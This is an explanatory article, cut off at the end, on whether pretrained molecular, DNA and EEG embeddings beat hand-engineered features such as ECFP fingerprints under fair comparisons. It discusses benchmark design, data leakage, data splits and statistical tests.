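# Hand-engineered baselines against pretrained representations: what fair comparisons show

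## What is compared, and what makes a comparison fair

Machine-learning models work on numbers, so to classify molecules, brain recordings or documents, you first have to turn each item into a list of numbers. One way is to compute the list with a fixed rule that people designed rather than one learned from a large dataset. Numbers computed this way are called hand-engineered features. The other way is to pass the item through a neural network already trained on a large dataset and keep the vector that comes out, which is called a pretrained embedding. A network trained on broad data and meant for reuse across many tasks is called a foundation model.

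Papers that introduce pretrained models often report that their embeddings beat hand-engineered features. How much that result means depends on the baseline, the simpler method used for comparison. A strong baseline is one that has been implemented and tuned as well as a competent user would do it. The question is whether these papers lack strong baselines, because the simpler method was left out or badly run, and how much of the reported advantage remains when both methods get the same data, tuning and scoring.

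The molecule 6-methoxyquinazoline, which consists of two fused rings and a small side group, can be turned into a vector by a fixed rule or by a pretrained network. The extended-connectivity fingerprint (ECFP) is a fixed rule. For each atom, it takes the surrounding patch of bonded atoms, converts the patch into an integer and maps that integer to a position in a vector of fixed length. In the count version, each entry is the number of patches mapped to that position. MoLFormer is a network trained to fill in hidden pieces of molecules written as lines of text, using a very large collection of them. It can turn the line for this molecule, COc1ccc2ncncc2c1, into a vector too, but nobody decided beforehand what any entry should stand for. Either vector can then go into the same classifier, which learns from labelled examples to predict, for instance, whether a molecule is toxic.

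Praski, Adamczyk and Czech (2025) compared 22 pretrained models with three fingerprints on 25 datasets in *Benchmarking Pretrained Molecular Embedding Models For Molecular Representation Learning*. They trained the same three types of classifier on each set of vectors, tuned them the same way, and scored them by AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (50% for guessing, 100% for a perfect ranking). The pretrained model MoLFormer averaged 79.80%, and the ECFP count fingerprint averaged 79.89%.

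### Frozen evaluation and fine-tuning

Praski and colleagues used frozen evaluation, which keeps the pretrained network's weights fixed and trains only a small classifier, called the probe, on top. Fine-tuning continues to train the network's weights on the target task. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, write the prediction for an input $x$ as $v^\top g_B(x)$, where $g_B$ is the network with weights $B$ and $v$ is a linear probe. Frozen evaluation holds $B$ at its pretrained value and fits only $v$, while fine-tuning starts $B$ at that value and fits both $B$ and $v$.

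A frozen score measures what pretraining has already put into the vector, whereas a fine-tuned score measures how good a predictor one can get by starting from the pretrained network. *Separating Representation from Reconstruction Enables Scalable Text Encoders* (2026) justifies freezing for this reason. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) uses the gap between the two scores to estimate how much a language model still had to learn during fine-tuning. (Its "frozen" probe does retrain the vectors that stand for individual words, so "frozen" doesn't always mean that everything stayed fixed.) Praski and colleagues also give practical reasons to freeze, since similarity search uses embeddings as they are and a complex model fine-tuned on very little data would overfit severely.

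A fine-tuned model can score lower than the same model with its pretrained features frozen. Across ten image benchmarks, Kumar and colleagues found that fine-tuning raised average accuracy from 83% to 85% on test images that resembled the training images, but lowered it from 66% to 59% on images from a different source. Their explanation is that training changes the features only along directions that occur in the training data. The other directions keep their old values, and the probe handles them badly because it has adapted to the changed features. The effect occurs only when the pretrained features are good and the test data differ greatly from the training data. Models also rank differently under the two procedures. In *A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised Pre-training with Image Classification* (2024), the ranking from a linear probe had an average correlation of 0.90 with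 the rankings from other procedures on the same data, compared with 0.79 for the ranking from full fine-tuning.

A fingerprint has no weights to fine-tune, so freezing the network gives a cleaner comparison of the features than fine-tuning it would. This comparison does not settle which method a practitioner should use, because a model that only ties with a fingerprint while frozen may outperform it after fine-tuning.

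A third design joins both vectors and tests whether the embedding adds anything. Civale, Bagdanov and Magi (2026), in *What DNA Foundation Models Learn Beyond Sequence Composition*, did this for five frozen DNA models on 57 datasets. Their hand-engineered features were k-mer frequencies, the share of a sequence that each possible run of k letters makes up, with k set to 6. Adding the embedding from NTv3 improved results on 46 of the 57 datasets, by 0.072 on average on the Matthews correlation coefficient, on which guessing scores 0 and perfect classification scores 1. Adding the embedding from Evo2 lowered the average by 0.075. Giving a classifier more information can therefore make it worse, at least with the random forest (an ensemble of decision trees) that they used.

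### Kinds of simple baseline

"Simple baseline" covers several things that have little in common apart from being cheaper than a foundation model.

The baselines discussed so far pair fixed features, such as ECFP counts or k-mer frequencies, with a standard classifier, such as a random forest or logistic regression. A statistical rule is simpler because it need not compute any description of the individual item. It may predict the average outcome in the training data for every new case, or forecast next January's sales by repeating last January's. A third kind of baseline is a small network that learns its own features, but only from the target task's labelled examples.

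Only fixed features are hand-engineered in the strict sense. When a small network trained only on the task beats a foundation model, the result is evidence against the value of that model's pretraining, but not evidence that people design better features than networks learn. The definition of hand-engineered can considerably change a headline result. Guo and Ding (2026), in *Do Larger Models Really Win in Drug Discovery?*, tested four families of models in 156 comparisons. Fixed fingerprints and descriptors with classical classifiers came first in 47.4% of them, and small graph networks trained on each task alone came first in another 21.8%. Neither group uses pretraining, but counting both as hand-engineered would raise that category's share of wins to about 69%.

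Some methods are borderline cases. CLAMP, one of the models in the benchmark by Praski and colleagues, feeds three fingerprints into a two-layer network trained on a database of drug assays. Its output is a pretrained embedding by the definition above, even though people designed all its inputs.

### What has to match

A difference in scores is evidence about the features only if both sides use the same input data, split, tuning budget, probe, rule for choosing the final model, metric and statistical test. A mismatch in any of these can by itself make one side appear better.

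If one side receives more input data, it can win on the extra data alone. *Comparing the Performance of Foundation Model Derived Embeddings with Traditional Approaches* (2026) predicted the spread of head and neck cancer from CT scans. The foundation model received whole, uncropped slices, while the hand-engineered image measurements and the input to a comparison network came from the tumour region only. The embeddings did as well or better, but the rest of the slice could explain this as easily as the pretraining. A less visible advantage is leakage, where information from the test data reaches a model before the test. Zare (2026), in *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks*, tested five pretrained models of brain recordings on seizure detection. BIOT reached an AUROC of 87.5%, compared with 79.3% for the next best model, REVE, but BIOT's pretraining data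 had included the dataset used for the test.

The split, the rule that divides the data into training, validation and test parts, can favour methods that recognise near-duplicates or methods that generalise further. A random split leaves closely related molecules in both the training and test sets. Guo and Ding found that classical models won 38 of 52 comparisons under a random split, 25 under a split that kept molecules with the same core structure together, and 11 under one that kept whole regions of chemical space together. All three splits are legitimate and correspond to different uses of the model.

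An unequal tuning budget favours whichever method got more of it. The budget is the number of configurations tried, or the amount of compute used, to choose a method's settings. Lafrance (2026), in *When Tabular Foundation Models Transfer Across Modalities*, gives an example from his own work. In an early version of his benchmark, his method beat an untuned probe by 41 percentage points on three audio datasets. The gains disappeared when he ran a tuned ensemble of decision trees on the same features.

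Using the same probe on both sides can still favour one kind of vector. ECFP count vectors are mostly zeros, and they do better with tree-based classifiers than with linear ones. In Praski and colleagues' results, the pretrained model R-MAT leads ECFP by 2.65 points of AUROC with a linear probe, by 0.5 points with a random forest, and by almost 5 points with a nearest-neighbour probe, which classifies an item by the labels of the most similar training items. A fair comparison should therefore let each side use a probe that suits it, chosen on validation data.

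A comparison favours any side that may use the test data to choose its final model. Researchers often have many versions of a method to pick from (settings, training steps, random seeds), and picking by test score inflates the reported result. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured how this affects rankings, with eight networks on each of five datasets. When one network could choose its settings on the test set while its rivals kept their scores from tuning without it, 18 of the 40 networks overtook a rival. When all of them chose on the test set, all the scores were still too high, but only 2 of the 40 networks changed rank.

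Baselines can also benefit from such selection. Civale and colleagues found that the DNA model Caduceus lost to k-mer frequencies on 26 of 57 datasets with k fixed at 6. When they picked the best k for each dataset afterwards, it lost on 32, which turned its narrow overall win into a narrow loss. They rightly treat the fixed k as the real baseline, because nobody can choose k in hindsight on new data.

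A metric can favour one side by how it weights datasets or cases. In the benchmark by Praski and colleagues, the pretrained model CDDD has a higher mean AUROC than ECFP (80.60% to 79.89%) but a worse mean rank (7.64 to 7.52, where lower is better). This can happen when a model wins by large margins on a few datasets. The unit of scoring can also change the result. Zare compared REVE with simple features at telling Alzheimer's patients from healthy people. REVE was ahead when each four-second piece of recording was scored separately (82.8% to 80.6%), but the simple features were ahead when each person got one score (87.8% to 86.7%). A clinic would presumably care about the per-person score.

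A statistical test can favour a new method if noise counts as an improvement, or an old one if a real difference goes undetected. For datasets of 500 to 100,000 molecules, *A Systematic Survey and Benchmark of Deep Learning for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) relays Ash and colleagues' advice to repeat five-fold cross-validation five times, with the same splits for every method, and test the 25 paired scores. A significant difference may still be too small to matter, so some researchers set a margin of practical equivalence before they compare. Setting it after seeing the results would let them more or less choose the outcome. Praski and colleagues define their margin on the probability that one model beats another on a dataset. If anything between 45% and 55% counts as a tie, CLAMP and R-MAT both beat ECFP. At their chosen margin of 35% to 65%, only CLAMP does, and at 30% to 70%, no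 model does.

Even a comparison that gets all of this right covers only particular models, and its findings may not hold for later versions. *Do Tabular Foundation Models Still Need Feature Engineering?* (2026) added hand-made features to the inputs of successive versions of TabPFN, a foundation model for tables. The largest gain from any addition on each dataset had a median of 1.21 points of F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, with version 1 and 0.25 points with version 3. The typical addition did not help any version.

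### What "under-reported" means

Critics who say that papers under-report simple baselines may mean that the papers omit them. Civale and colleagues make this complaint about evaluations of DNA models, where k-mer frequencies are "not consistently included" even though they take almost no computation.

A baseline can also be present but badly run, with too little tuning, an unsuitable probe or outdated features. In Zare's per-piece Alzheimer's comparison, REVE scored 82.8%, which lies between two hand-engineered baselines. The simple baseline, mostly the power of the signal in standard frequency bands, scored 80.6%. The richer one, which adds measures such as the coherence between electrodes, scored 83.5%. A paper with only the simple baseline would have reported a win for the foundation model, though all these gaps are small next to the variation between test folds. Adding features does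 not reliably make a baseline stronger, either. On telling Alzheimer's disease from frontotemporal dementia, the richer baseline scored 64.3% and the simple one 67.1%, so using only the richer one would have made REVE look better by comparison.

Finally, a competitor may be run properly but left out of the main results. Lafrance's main tables compare his method with tuned classifiers on the same frozen features. Results for the fine-tuned specialist networks, which he says usually win on quality, are in an appendix. In this case the competitor left out is a neural network, but the choice of what goes in the main tables can also disadvantage hand-engineered features. Guo and Ding's main tables give scores from each neural network's best training step on the held-out data. Their supplement gives scores from the last three steps, where the neural networks win less often. Both papers disclose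 the choice in the main text, but a reader who copies numbers from the main tables will miss it.

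## Molecular fingerprints against pretrained chemistry models

Chemists could turn molecules into useful vectors long before anyone pretrained a network on them. Rogers and Hahn's *Extended-connectivity fingerprints* (2010) described the ECFP, which built on an idea Morgan published in 1965 and was designed specifically for predicting a molecule's activity from its structure. The November 2026 version of Praski and colleagues' benchmark, the latest, compares ECFP with 24 pretrained models. Only CheMeleon does better, and it was pretrained to predict features that chemists had designed. In an earlier version, a different model ranked first, but it lost its lead once the researchers removed leaked data.

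### From atoms to a vector

The fingerprint algorithm starts by giving every atom except hydrogen an integer. According to Blopig, a research group's blog, this integer depends on properties including the atom's element, mass and charge, its numbers of hydrogen and non-hydrogen neighbours, and often whether it is in a ring. A hash function, which turns any input into an integer in a fixed but arbitrary way, converts these properties into a number between 1 and $2^{32}$. Atoms with the same properties get the same number, so the twelve non-hydrogen atoms of 6-methoxyquinazoline get only five different integers: one for the five ring carbons that carry a hydrogen, one for the three ring carbons that don't, one for the two nitrogens, and one each for the oxygen and the methyl carbon.

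In each round, the algorithm combines an atom's integer with those of its neighbours and hashes the result, so that the new integer stands for the atom plus everything one bond away. After one round, the twelve atoms have eleven different integers. The carbon between the two nitrogens no longer matches the other ring carbons. Two adjacent carbons still share an integer, because each sits between a carbon with a hydrogen and a carbon without one, but a second round separates them. It is common to stop after two rounds (radius 2), which corresponds to a patch four bonds across, hence the 4 in ECFP4.

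The algorithm keeps the integers from every round, so the fingerprint describes patches of several sizes. If an integer occurs more than once, the algorithm either deletes the duplicates or counts them, as Depth-First's *Computing Extended Connectivity Fingerprints* (2019) explains.

Different molecules have different numbers of patches, but a classifier needs vectors of equal length. The usual solution is folding, which uses a second hash function $h$ to send each integer to one of $L$ positions, where $L$ is often 1,024 or 2,048. If $\mathcal{I}$ is the molecule's set of integers, entry $i$ of the binary fingerprint is

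$$F_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if some } J \in \mathcal{I} \text{ has } h(J) = i,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Folding can put unrelated patches in the same position in both the binary and the count version, and the classifier then can't tell them apart. *Sort & Slice* (Dablander, Hanser and colleagues, 2024) removed these collisions by keeping only the $L$ patches that occur in the most training molecules and giving each its own position. This version predicted better than folding across different tasks, splits and classifiers. Folding is still the default, so a typical paper doesn't use the strongest fingerprint available.

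The choice between counts and binary entries also matters. In the earlier results of Praski and colleagues, the binary version averaged an AUROC of 78.94%, almost one percentage point below the count version. MoLFormer and Mol2vec, another pretrained model, scored between the two. A paper that used the binary version as its baseline could have reported that both models beat the fingerprint.

### A benchmark that changed its winner

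Praski and colleagues took their 25 classification datasets from two public collections. The datasets range from 475 to 93,087 molecules, with labels such as liver injury, inhibition of liver enzymes and activity against HIV. They split the data by scaffold, the core ring structure of a molecule, so that the classifier is tested on cores absent from its training data. Random splits suit fingerprints better, since Guo and Ding's classical models won more often under them.

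They trained a random forest, a logistic regression and a nearest-neighbour classifier on the fingerprints and the frozen embeddings, with 20 settings to choose from in total. The main results use the best of the three classifiers on each dataset. In the earlier version, choosing the best classifier instead of always using a random forest helped the leading embeddings more than the fingerprint, adding 1.35 points for CLAMP and 0.87 for R-MAT, but only 0.44 for ECFP.

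CLAMP had the highest mean AUROC in that earlier version, at 82.55%, ahead of R-MAT at 80.83%. This result was not clear evidence against hand-engineered features, because CLAMP takes fingerprints as input. *Tabular foundation models for in-context prediction of molecular properties* (2026) describes CLAMP's pretraining as teaching the network to match molecules with text descriptions of drug assays.

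The assay labels used to pretrain CLAMP came from PubChem, a public chemical database, and many of them also appear in the benchmark datasets. CLAMP's developers had removed the test molecules of only one of the two benchmark collections. For the revision, Praski and colleagues deleted every benchmark molecule from the pretraining data and retrained CLAMP with the original code and settings. Its score fell by almost four points, to 78.61%, and its verdict changed from "better" to "worse". Leakage may account for slightly less than the full drop, because they also deleted molecules that were in the datasets' training parts, and some of that information would have been fair to use.

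| Representation | Earlier mean AUROC | Earlier verdict against ECFP | Revised mean AUROC | Revised verdict against ECFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheMeleon | not included | – | 81.17% | better |
| R-MAT | 80.83% | equivalent | 80.91% | equivalent |
| CDDD | 80.60% | equivalent | 80.63% | equivalent |
| ECFP (counts) | 79.89% | – | 79.95% | – |
| MoLFormer | 79.80% | worse | 79.80% | equivalent |
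| CLAMP | 82.55% | better | 78.61% | worse |
| GraphFP | 59.67% | worse | 76.68% | worse |

GraphFP is a pretrained graph network, despite its name. Its score changed even more than CLAMP's, rising 17 points. In the earlier version, its embeddings had scored 50% with the nearest-neighbour classifier, which is no better than guessing. Most likely, something went wrong when the researchers first ran the model. A benchmark that covers dozens of networks can run some of them badly, although critics of pretrained models usually worry about badly run baselines. GraphFP still scores below ECFP after the correction, so the error exaggerated a real gap.

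### How the test reaches a verdict

The conclusions in the table come from a Bayesian Bradley-Terry test, which counts wins instead of averaging scores. Wainer, who developed the test in *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022), argues that averages are misleading because raising accuracy from 96% to 98% means more than raising it from 76% to 78%, although both add the same amount to a mean.

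For each pair of models $i$ and $j$, let $W_{ij}$ be the number of datasets on which $i$ beats $j$. Praski and colleagues treat a difference of at most 0.01 in AUROC as a tie, and a tie adds one win to each side. The test gives every model a hidden ability $\beta$ and assumes that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{\beta_i}}{e^{\beta_i}+e^{\beta_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_i-\beta_j)}}.$$

Two models with equal abilities each win half the time. An ability gap of 0.62 gives the stronger model a 65% chance of winning. The test estimates all the abilities together from the full table of wins and assumes they come from a common bell curve, which pulls extreme estimates towards the middle. For each pair, the result is a distribution of plausible win probabilities, called the posterior.

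Praski and colleagues set the zone of practical equivalence at 35% to 65%. If at least 95% of the posterior lies inside the zone, the two models count as equivalent. If not, model $i$ is better when at least 95% of the posterior lies above one half, and worse when at most 5% does. Otherwise, the evidence is inconclusive.

A simplified calculation for one pair of models shows that a single dataset can decide whether there is a verdict. Suppose that there are no ties and no other models, and that every win probability is equally likely beforehand. If a model wins 17 of 25 datasets (a win share of 0.68), about 96% of its posterior lies above one half and 41% lies inside the zone, so the verdict is "better". If it wins 16 (a share of 0.64), those figures become 92% and 57%, and the result is inconclusive.

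A model can be rated "better" with an average win probability below 65%. In the earlier version, CLAMP averaged 62% against ECFP, which is inside the zone, but it counted as better because 16% of its posterior lay outside. R-MAT averaged 57%. By this test it almost certainly had an edge, since 99% of its posterior lay above one half, but the edge was almost certainly small, since 99% also lay inside the zone. The verdict was therefore "equivalent".

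In the revision, CheMeleon has 12 wins, 2 losses and 11 ties against ECFP. Each tie counts as a win for both sides, so the record becomes 23 wins to 13, or 64% for CheMeleon. Under Wainer's default, which gives each side half the ties, rounded up, it would be 18 to 8, or 69%. In the simplified calculation, the 23–13 record would only just pass, with 95.1% of the posterior above one half. In the full test, every verdict against ECFP has at least 99.4% support, partly because the test also uses CheMeleon's and ECFP's results against the other 26 representations.

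Borrowing evidence this way is useful, but it probably makes the test's results look more certain than they are. If ECFP happens to do badly on one test set, it loses to many models there, and the test counts each loss as separate evidence. Praski and colleagues recognise this problem for variants of the same architecture, such as small and large versions of one network, so they keep only one variant of each in the final fit. A weaker form of the problem should remain, because all 28 representations are evaluated on the same 25 test sets.

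### How much "equivalent" can hide

In the revision, five pretrained models that count as equivalent to ECFP have a higher mean AUROC than ECFP. R-MAT leads by 0.96 points, CDDD by 0.68, MolBERT by 0.56, MAT by 0.19 and ChemBERTa by 0.06. The abstract's statement that all networks except CheMeleon failed to outperform ECFP accurately reports the test result, but it doesn't show that those networks are worse than ECFP.

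The width of the zone affects the result. Wainer proposed a 45–55% zone, under which R-MAT also beat ECFP in the earlier version. Praski and colleagues widened it to avoid false claims of superiority among so many models. That aim is reasonable, but the wider zone also counts a modest real advantage as a tie. This may be the right call for someone choosing a method, since the networks take far more compute to run, but it discards some of the evidence on whether learned features contain more information.

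Models close to a threshold can also change category for reasons that have little to do with their quality. MoLFormer's mean score was the same in both versions, but it counted as worse in the earlier one and equivalent in the revision. In the earlier version, 93% of its posterior lay inside the zone, just short of the required 95%. For comparison, the revision also applies a stricter rule from Wainer, under which a model counts as better only if its average win probability exceeds 70%. CLAMP's earlier win, at 62%, would have been inconclusive under that rule even with the leaked labels.

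The tie threshold also differs between the main text, which gives 0.01, or 1%, and a supplementary note, which gives 0.01%, a hundred times smaller. CheMeleon and ECFP could hardly have tied on 11 datasets under the smaller threshold, so the revision must have used the larger one. Most of the leading models are less than a point apart, so the choice of threshold determines how many datasets count as ties.

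The selection of variants favoured the neural networks. Praski and colleagues tested 53 variants and kept the best one of each architecture, judged on the same 25 datasets they used for the comparison. A network with six variants therefore had six chances to do well by luck. Fingerprints could also use either counts or binary entries, but the researchers fixed that choice by design. The networks' advantage cannot explain why most of them failed to beat ECFP. When the researchers used the fit with all 53 variants instead, only the conclusion about Mol2vec changed, from worse to equivalent.

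Data that nobody had in mind when designing the models provide a better check on CheMeleon's win. Praski and colleagues collected 11 more datasets, mostly on toxicity and on how the body absorbs drugs, and compared CheMeleon with ECFP by five-fold cross-validation, keeping molecules with the same scaffold in the same fold. This time their test estimated the size of the difference and treated anything under one point of AUROC as equivalent. The result was inconclusive, and they recommend trying both representations on a new problem. The only "better" verdict in the revision therefore comes from the two collections that model developers have used for years.

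### Networks that learn the chemists' features

Before this benchmark, Sun, Dai and Yu (2022) had already questioned chemical pretraining in *Does GNN Pretraining Help Molecular Representation?* They studied graph neural networks, which update each atom's representation from its neighbours in rounds, much as ECFP does, but with trained weights instead of a hash function. They found that self-supervised pretraining, which needs no experimental labels, often gave no statistically significant gain over training from scratch. Pretraining on labelled data helped more, but the gain could shrink with richer input features or more balanced splits.

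The pretraining task may explain much of this. In the revision by Praski and colleagues, only CheMeleon, R-MAT, MolBERT and ChemBERTa have a better mean rank than ECFP. All four learned to predict molecular descriptors, which are numbers, such as atom counts or measures of shape, that chemistry software computes from a structure by fixed rules. The other networks learned other tasks, such as filling in hidden parts of a molecule.

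ChemBERTa gives the cleanest evidence because some versions were pretrained to predict descriptors and others to fill in hidden text. With pretraining sets of 5, 10 and 77 million molecules, the descriptor versions beat the text versions by 5.4, 3.5 and 6.6 points of mean AUROC. More data did not make up for the weaker task, since the text version trained on 77 million molecules scored 72.92%, lower than the text versions trained on 5 and 10 million.

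CheMeleon takes this approach furthest. In *Deep Learning Foundation Models from Classical Molecular Descriptors*, Burns, Zalte and colleagues (2025) trained a graph network on a million molecules to predict 1,613 descriptors from the Mordred software package. They chose descriptors because experimental labels are scarce and noisy, whereas software can compute descriptors exactly for any molecule. This also avoids CLAMP's problem, because even if a test molecule appears in the pretraining data, that data includes only descriptors computed from its structure, not its assay results.

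In Praski and colleagues' revision, frozen CheMeleon embeddings average 81.17%, compared with 80.22% for the Mordred descriptors that the network was trained to predict, using the same classifiers. This may be because the network arranges the information in a form that simple classifiers can use more easily.

Unlike the frozen comparison, Burns and colleagues fine-tuned CheMeleon on each task. Their strong fingerprint baseline was a random forest on ECFP-style counts with added physicochemical descriptors. They counted a model as winning a dataset if it scored best or was statistically indistinguishable from the best. Of 28 varied tasks from Polaris, a curated benchmark collection, CheMeleon won 21 and the random forest won 19. MoLFormer, pretrained on 1.1 billion molecules, won 11.

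The gap was much larger on MoleculeACE, which measures how well models predict the potency of drug candidates when small structural changes can have large effects. CheMeleon won 29 of its 30 datasets, and the random forest won 15. The same kind of graph network without pretraining won none, so the architecture alone probably doesn't explain CheMeleon's result. A small network that took the Mordred descriptors directly won five.

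These results are the best evidence that a pretrained model can clearly beat fingerprints. But Burns and colleagues did not tune any model on any dataset, which treats all models equally but doesn't show what a competent user would get from each method. They also repeated each experiment with five random seeds on one fixed test set, so the significance test accounts for variation in training but not in the choice of test molecules. Under these conditions, a lead of two datasets on Polaris is too small to mean much. The lead of 14 on MoleculeACE is harder to dismiss. It could come from fine-tuning or from the task, since predicting potency is a regression problem and Praski and colleagues tested only classification.

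Fine-tuning does not always help, however. In preliminary experiments for *On Improving Graph Neural Networks for QSAR by Pre-training on Extended-Connectivity Fingerprints*, Money-Kyrle, Dablander and colleagues (2026) found that it often had negligible benefit and sometimes hurt performance, so they went back to frozen embeddings. The datasets were probably too small for the size of the network.

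They trained their network on 462,189 molecules to predict the 2,048 binary entries of the ECFP4 fingerprint, after excluding any molecule too similar to one in the benchmarks. They compared its frozen embeddings with three fixed fingerprints, including the Sort & Slice version, using the same gradient-boosted decision trees for each. The main benchmark, Biogen, has 3,521 molecules and six measured properties, such as solubility and how fast the liver clears a drug. They grouped similar molecules, kept each group entirely in either the training set or the test set, and repeated five-fold cross-validation 199 times.

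The embeddings explained significantly more of the variation than every fixed fingerprint on five of the six properties, and on most of them they did better in all 199 repeats. The ordering is therefore very consistent on these molecules, but this consistency doesn't measure the size of the gain, and the repeats all reshuffle the same 3,521 molecules. The researchers also tuned the network more extensively. They ran a separate search for each of several pretrained versions and kept the best, but tried only two radii and two lengths for the fingerprints.

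It is less clear how much of this gain comes from pretraining. Money-Kyrle and colleagues also ran the network with random, untrained weights and fed its output to the same decision trees. Pretraining helped on only three of the six properties. On two more, a random network did about as well, provided that it used the same list of substructures as the pretrained one. On the last, how strongly a drug binds to proteins in human blood, the random networks did better. The list matters because each atom enters the network as a set of codes for the circular patches around it, the same patches that ECFP identifies. Hand-engineered features are therefore both the network's input and its training target.

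The choice of learning algorithm also changed the ranking. With decision trees, the embeddings performed worse than Sort & Slice fingerprints on four further regression tasks: two on how molecules behave in water and fat, and two on how strongly they bind to a protein. The researchers then tested both representations with kernel ridge regression, which predicts from a molecule's similarity to the training molecules, using a similarity measure suited to each kind of vector. With this method, the embeddings performed better on three of the four tasks, and there was no significant difference on the fourth. The researchers tentatively attribute the change to the way a decision tree splits on one entry at a time. This suits a fingerprint, where one entry often corresponds to one patch, but not an embedding that spreads the relevant information over many entries.

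Kernel ridge regression also improved the fingerprint's results on ten of the eleven regression tasks, so the decision trees had been worsening results for both the fingerprint and the pretrained models.

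## Drug-discovery models under three splits and two checkpoint rules

Praski and colleagues kept their chemistry networks frozen and split the molecules by scaffold. Guo and Ding fine-tuned their pretrained models and tested them under three splits. The kind of model that ranks first in their benchmark depends on the split and on two scoring choices, one of which favours neural networks and the other fingerprints.

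### The models and the tasks

The benchmark covers 26 endpoints, measured properties that a drug developer would want to predict. Six concern what the body does with a drug, such as whether it reaches the brain, and 17 concern toxicity. The other three measure a molecule's activity against the tuberculosis bacterium, the malaria parasite and EGFR, a protein that several cancer drugs block. The datasets have between 475 and 15,467 molecules. Twenty-three endpoints have yes-or-no values, and three have numerical values.

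Guo and Ding compared 27 models from four families:

- Sixteen classical models combine four sets of hand-engineered features with four learning algorithms. The features are ECFP4, the wider ECFP6, MACCS keys (a fixed list of substructures to check for) and descriptors from the RDKit software package. The algorithms are random forests, ExtraTrees (a variant with more randomness in how each tree splits), gradient-boosted trees and linear models.
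- Four graph networks learn each endpoint from scratch, without pretraining.
- Three sequence models, ChemBERTa, ChemBERTa2 and MoLFormer, were pretrained on molecules written as text and then fine-tuned on each endpoint.
- Four sets of rules come from the language models GPT5.5 and Opus 4.7. Each language model wrote a library of chemical rules, for example that nitro groups are a warning sign for DNA damage. A program then applies the rules without calling the language model again. Each library has one version with knowledge drawn from the training data and one without.

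Each yes-or-no endpoint has two scores, AUROC and PR-AUC. PR-AUC is the area under a curve that plots precision (the share of flagged molecules that are truly positive) against recall (the share of all positives flagged). Guessing gives a PR-AUC about equal to the share of positives in the data, so 0.9 can be excellent on one endpoint and no better than guessing on another. The scores for the three numerical endpoints are the mean absolute error and the correlation with the measured values.

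The 26 endpoints, two scores and three splits give 156 comparisons. The family with the best-scoring model wins each comparison. The comparisons are far from independent, because both scores use the same predictions and all three splits reuse the same molecules.

### Three ways to hold molecules out

Each split divides a dataset into five parts. The models train on four parts and predict the fifth, and this repeats until every part has been the test set once. The splits differ in how they assign molecules to the parts.

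Chemists who find a promising molecule usually make many variants of it. A random split ignores structure, so it puts close variants in both the training and test sets. A scaffold split groups molecules by their core, which is the rings and the links between them without the side groups, and puts each group entirely in one set.

The structure-separated split groups molecules by the similarity of their whole structures. Guo and Ding computed ECFP4 fingerprints, reduced them to fewer dimensions and clustered the molecules into five groups, each of which became one part of the split. The parts can differ a lot in size and in their share of positives, which makes some test scores noisy.

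In the EGFR data, the typical similarity between a test molecule and its nearest neighbour in the training data is 0.80 under the random split, 0.70 under the scaffold split and 0.46 under the structure-separated split. A similarity of 1 means the two molecules have identical fingerprints.

The scaffold split is therefore much closer to the random split than to the structure-separated one. One reason is that two cores count as different even if they differ by a single atom, so nearly identical molecules can still end up on opposite sides of the split. In *Chemical space separation*, Reimer, Do and Green (2026) compared several splitting methods with random splitting and concluded that scaffold splits are closer to random than researchers think. They concluded the same about splits based on UMAP, which places similar molecules near each other on a map.

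Guo and Ding match the random split to late-stage work within a closed collection of molecules, the scaffold split to the search for new cores around an early hit, and the structure-separated split to the search for hits in unfamiliar chemistry.

### How the winner changes

| Family | Random | Scaffold | Structure-separated | All 156 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical models | 38 (73.1%) | 25 (48.1%) | 11 (21.2%) | 74 (47.4%) |
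| Graph networks | 2 (3.8%) | 13 (25.0%) | 19 (36.5%) | 34 (21.8%) |
| Pretrained sequence models | 11 (21.2%) | 13 (25.0%) | 21 (40.4%) | 45 (28.8%) |
| Rules from language models | 1 (1.9%) | 1 (1.9%) | 1 (1.9%) | 3 (1.9%) |

The overall figure of 47.4% averages three quite different splits, so adding another random or structure-separated split would change it. The trend across the columns is more informative. Classical models dominate when the test molecules have close relatives in the training data, and pretrained models come first most often when they don't.

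In Guo and Ding's results, classical models lose the most as test molecules become less similar to the training molecules. On the toxicity endpoints, the average PR-AUC of the best classical model falls by 0.193 between the random and structure-separated splits, compared with 0.167 for sequence models and 0.157 for graph networks. A likely explanation is that a tree ensemble on fingerprints works partly by recognising substructures from a familiar series, which is very effective as long as the series is in the training data. Earlier critics of random splits were more worried about neural models. *Analyzing Learned Molecular Representations for Property Prediction* (2019) warned that these models could overfit the training data and still score well unless the test took shared scaffolds into account.

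The language models' rules fall by only 0.052 on the same endpoints, from 0.381 to 0.329. A rule about nitro groups applies equally well to familiar and unfamiliar molecules. But the rules start so low that they still score below every trained family under the hardest split.

The structure-separated split may also put ECFP models at a particular disadvantage, because it uses ECFP4 to measure the distance between molecules. The test molecules are therefore ones whose ECFP4 fingerprints are unlike those in the training set. When ExtraTrees predicts solubility under this split, its mean error is 1.692 with ECFP4 and 0.837 with RDKit descriptors. Some of that gap is unrelated to the split, since descriptors such as estimated fat-solubility are relevant to solubility in water. Still, the fingerprint models might do better under a split based on a different measure of distance.

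Guo and Ding varied the training set size on four endpoints and found that pretraining did not consistently help most when labelled molecules were scarce. EGFR did fit this pattern, with MoLFormer ahead at 500 training molecules and a random forest on ECFP4 ahead from 1,000 onwards. SR-MMP, one of the toxicity assays, showed the opposite, with ExtraTrees ahead at 500 and 1,000 and ChemBERTa2 ahead from 3,000. On tuberculosis, the random forest led at every size.

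### Choosing the epoch on the test data

A neural network trains in epochs, each one pass through the training data. Its score on new molecules can rise or fall from one epoch to the next, so researchers have to choose which epoch's network to keep. They usually set aside some of the training data as a validation set and keep the network that scores best on it.

Guo and Ding had no validation set, and their main tables report each network's score from its best epoch on the held-out data. This helps only the networks, because a random forest or a linear model has no epochs to choose from.

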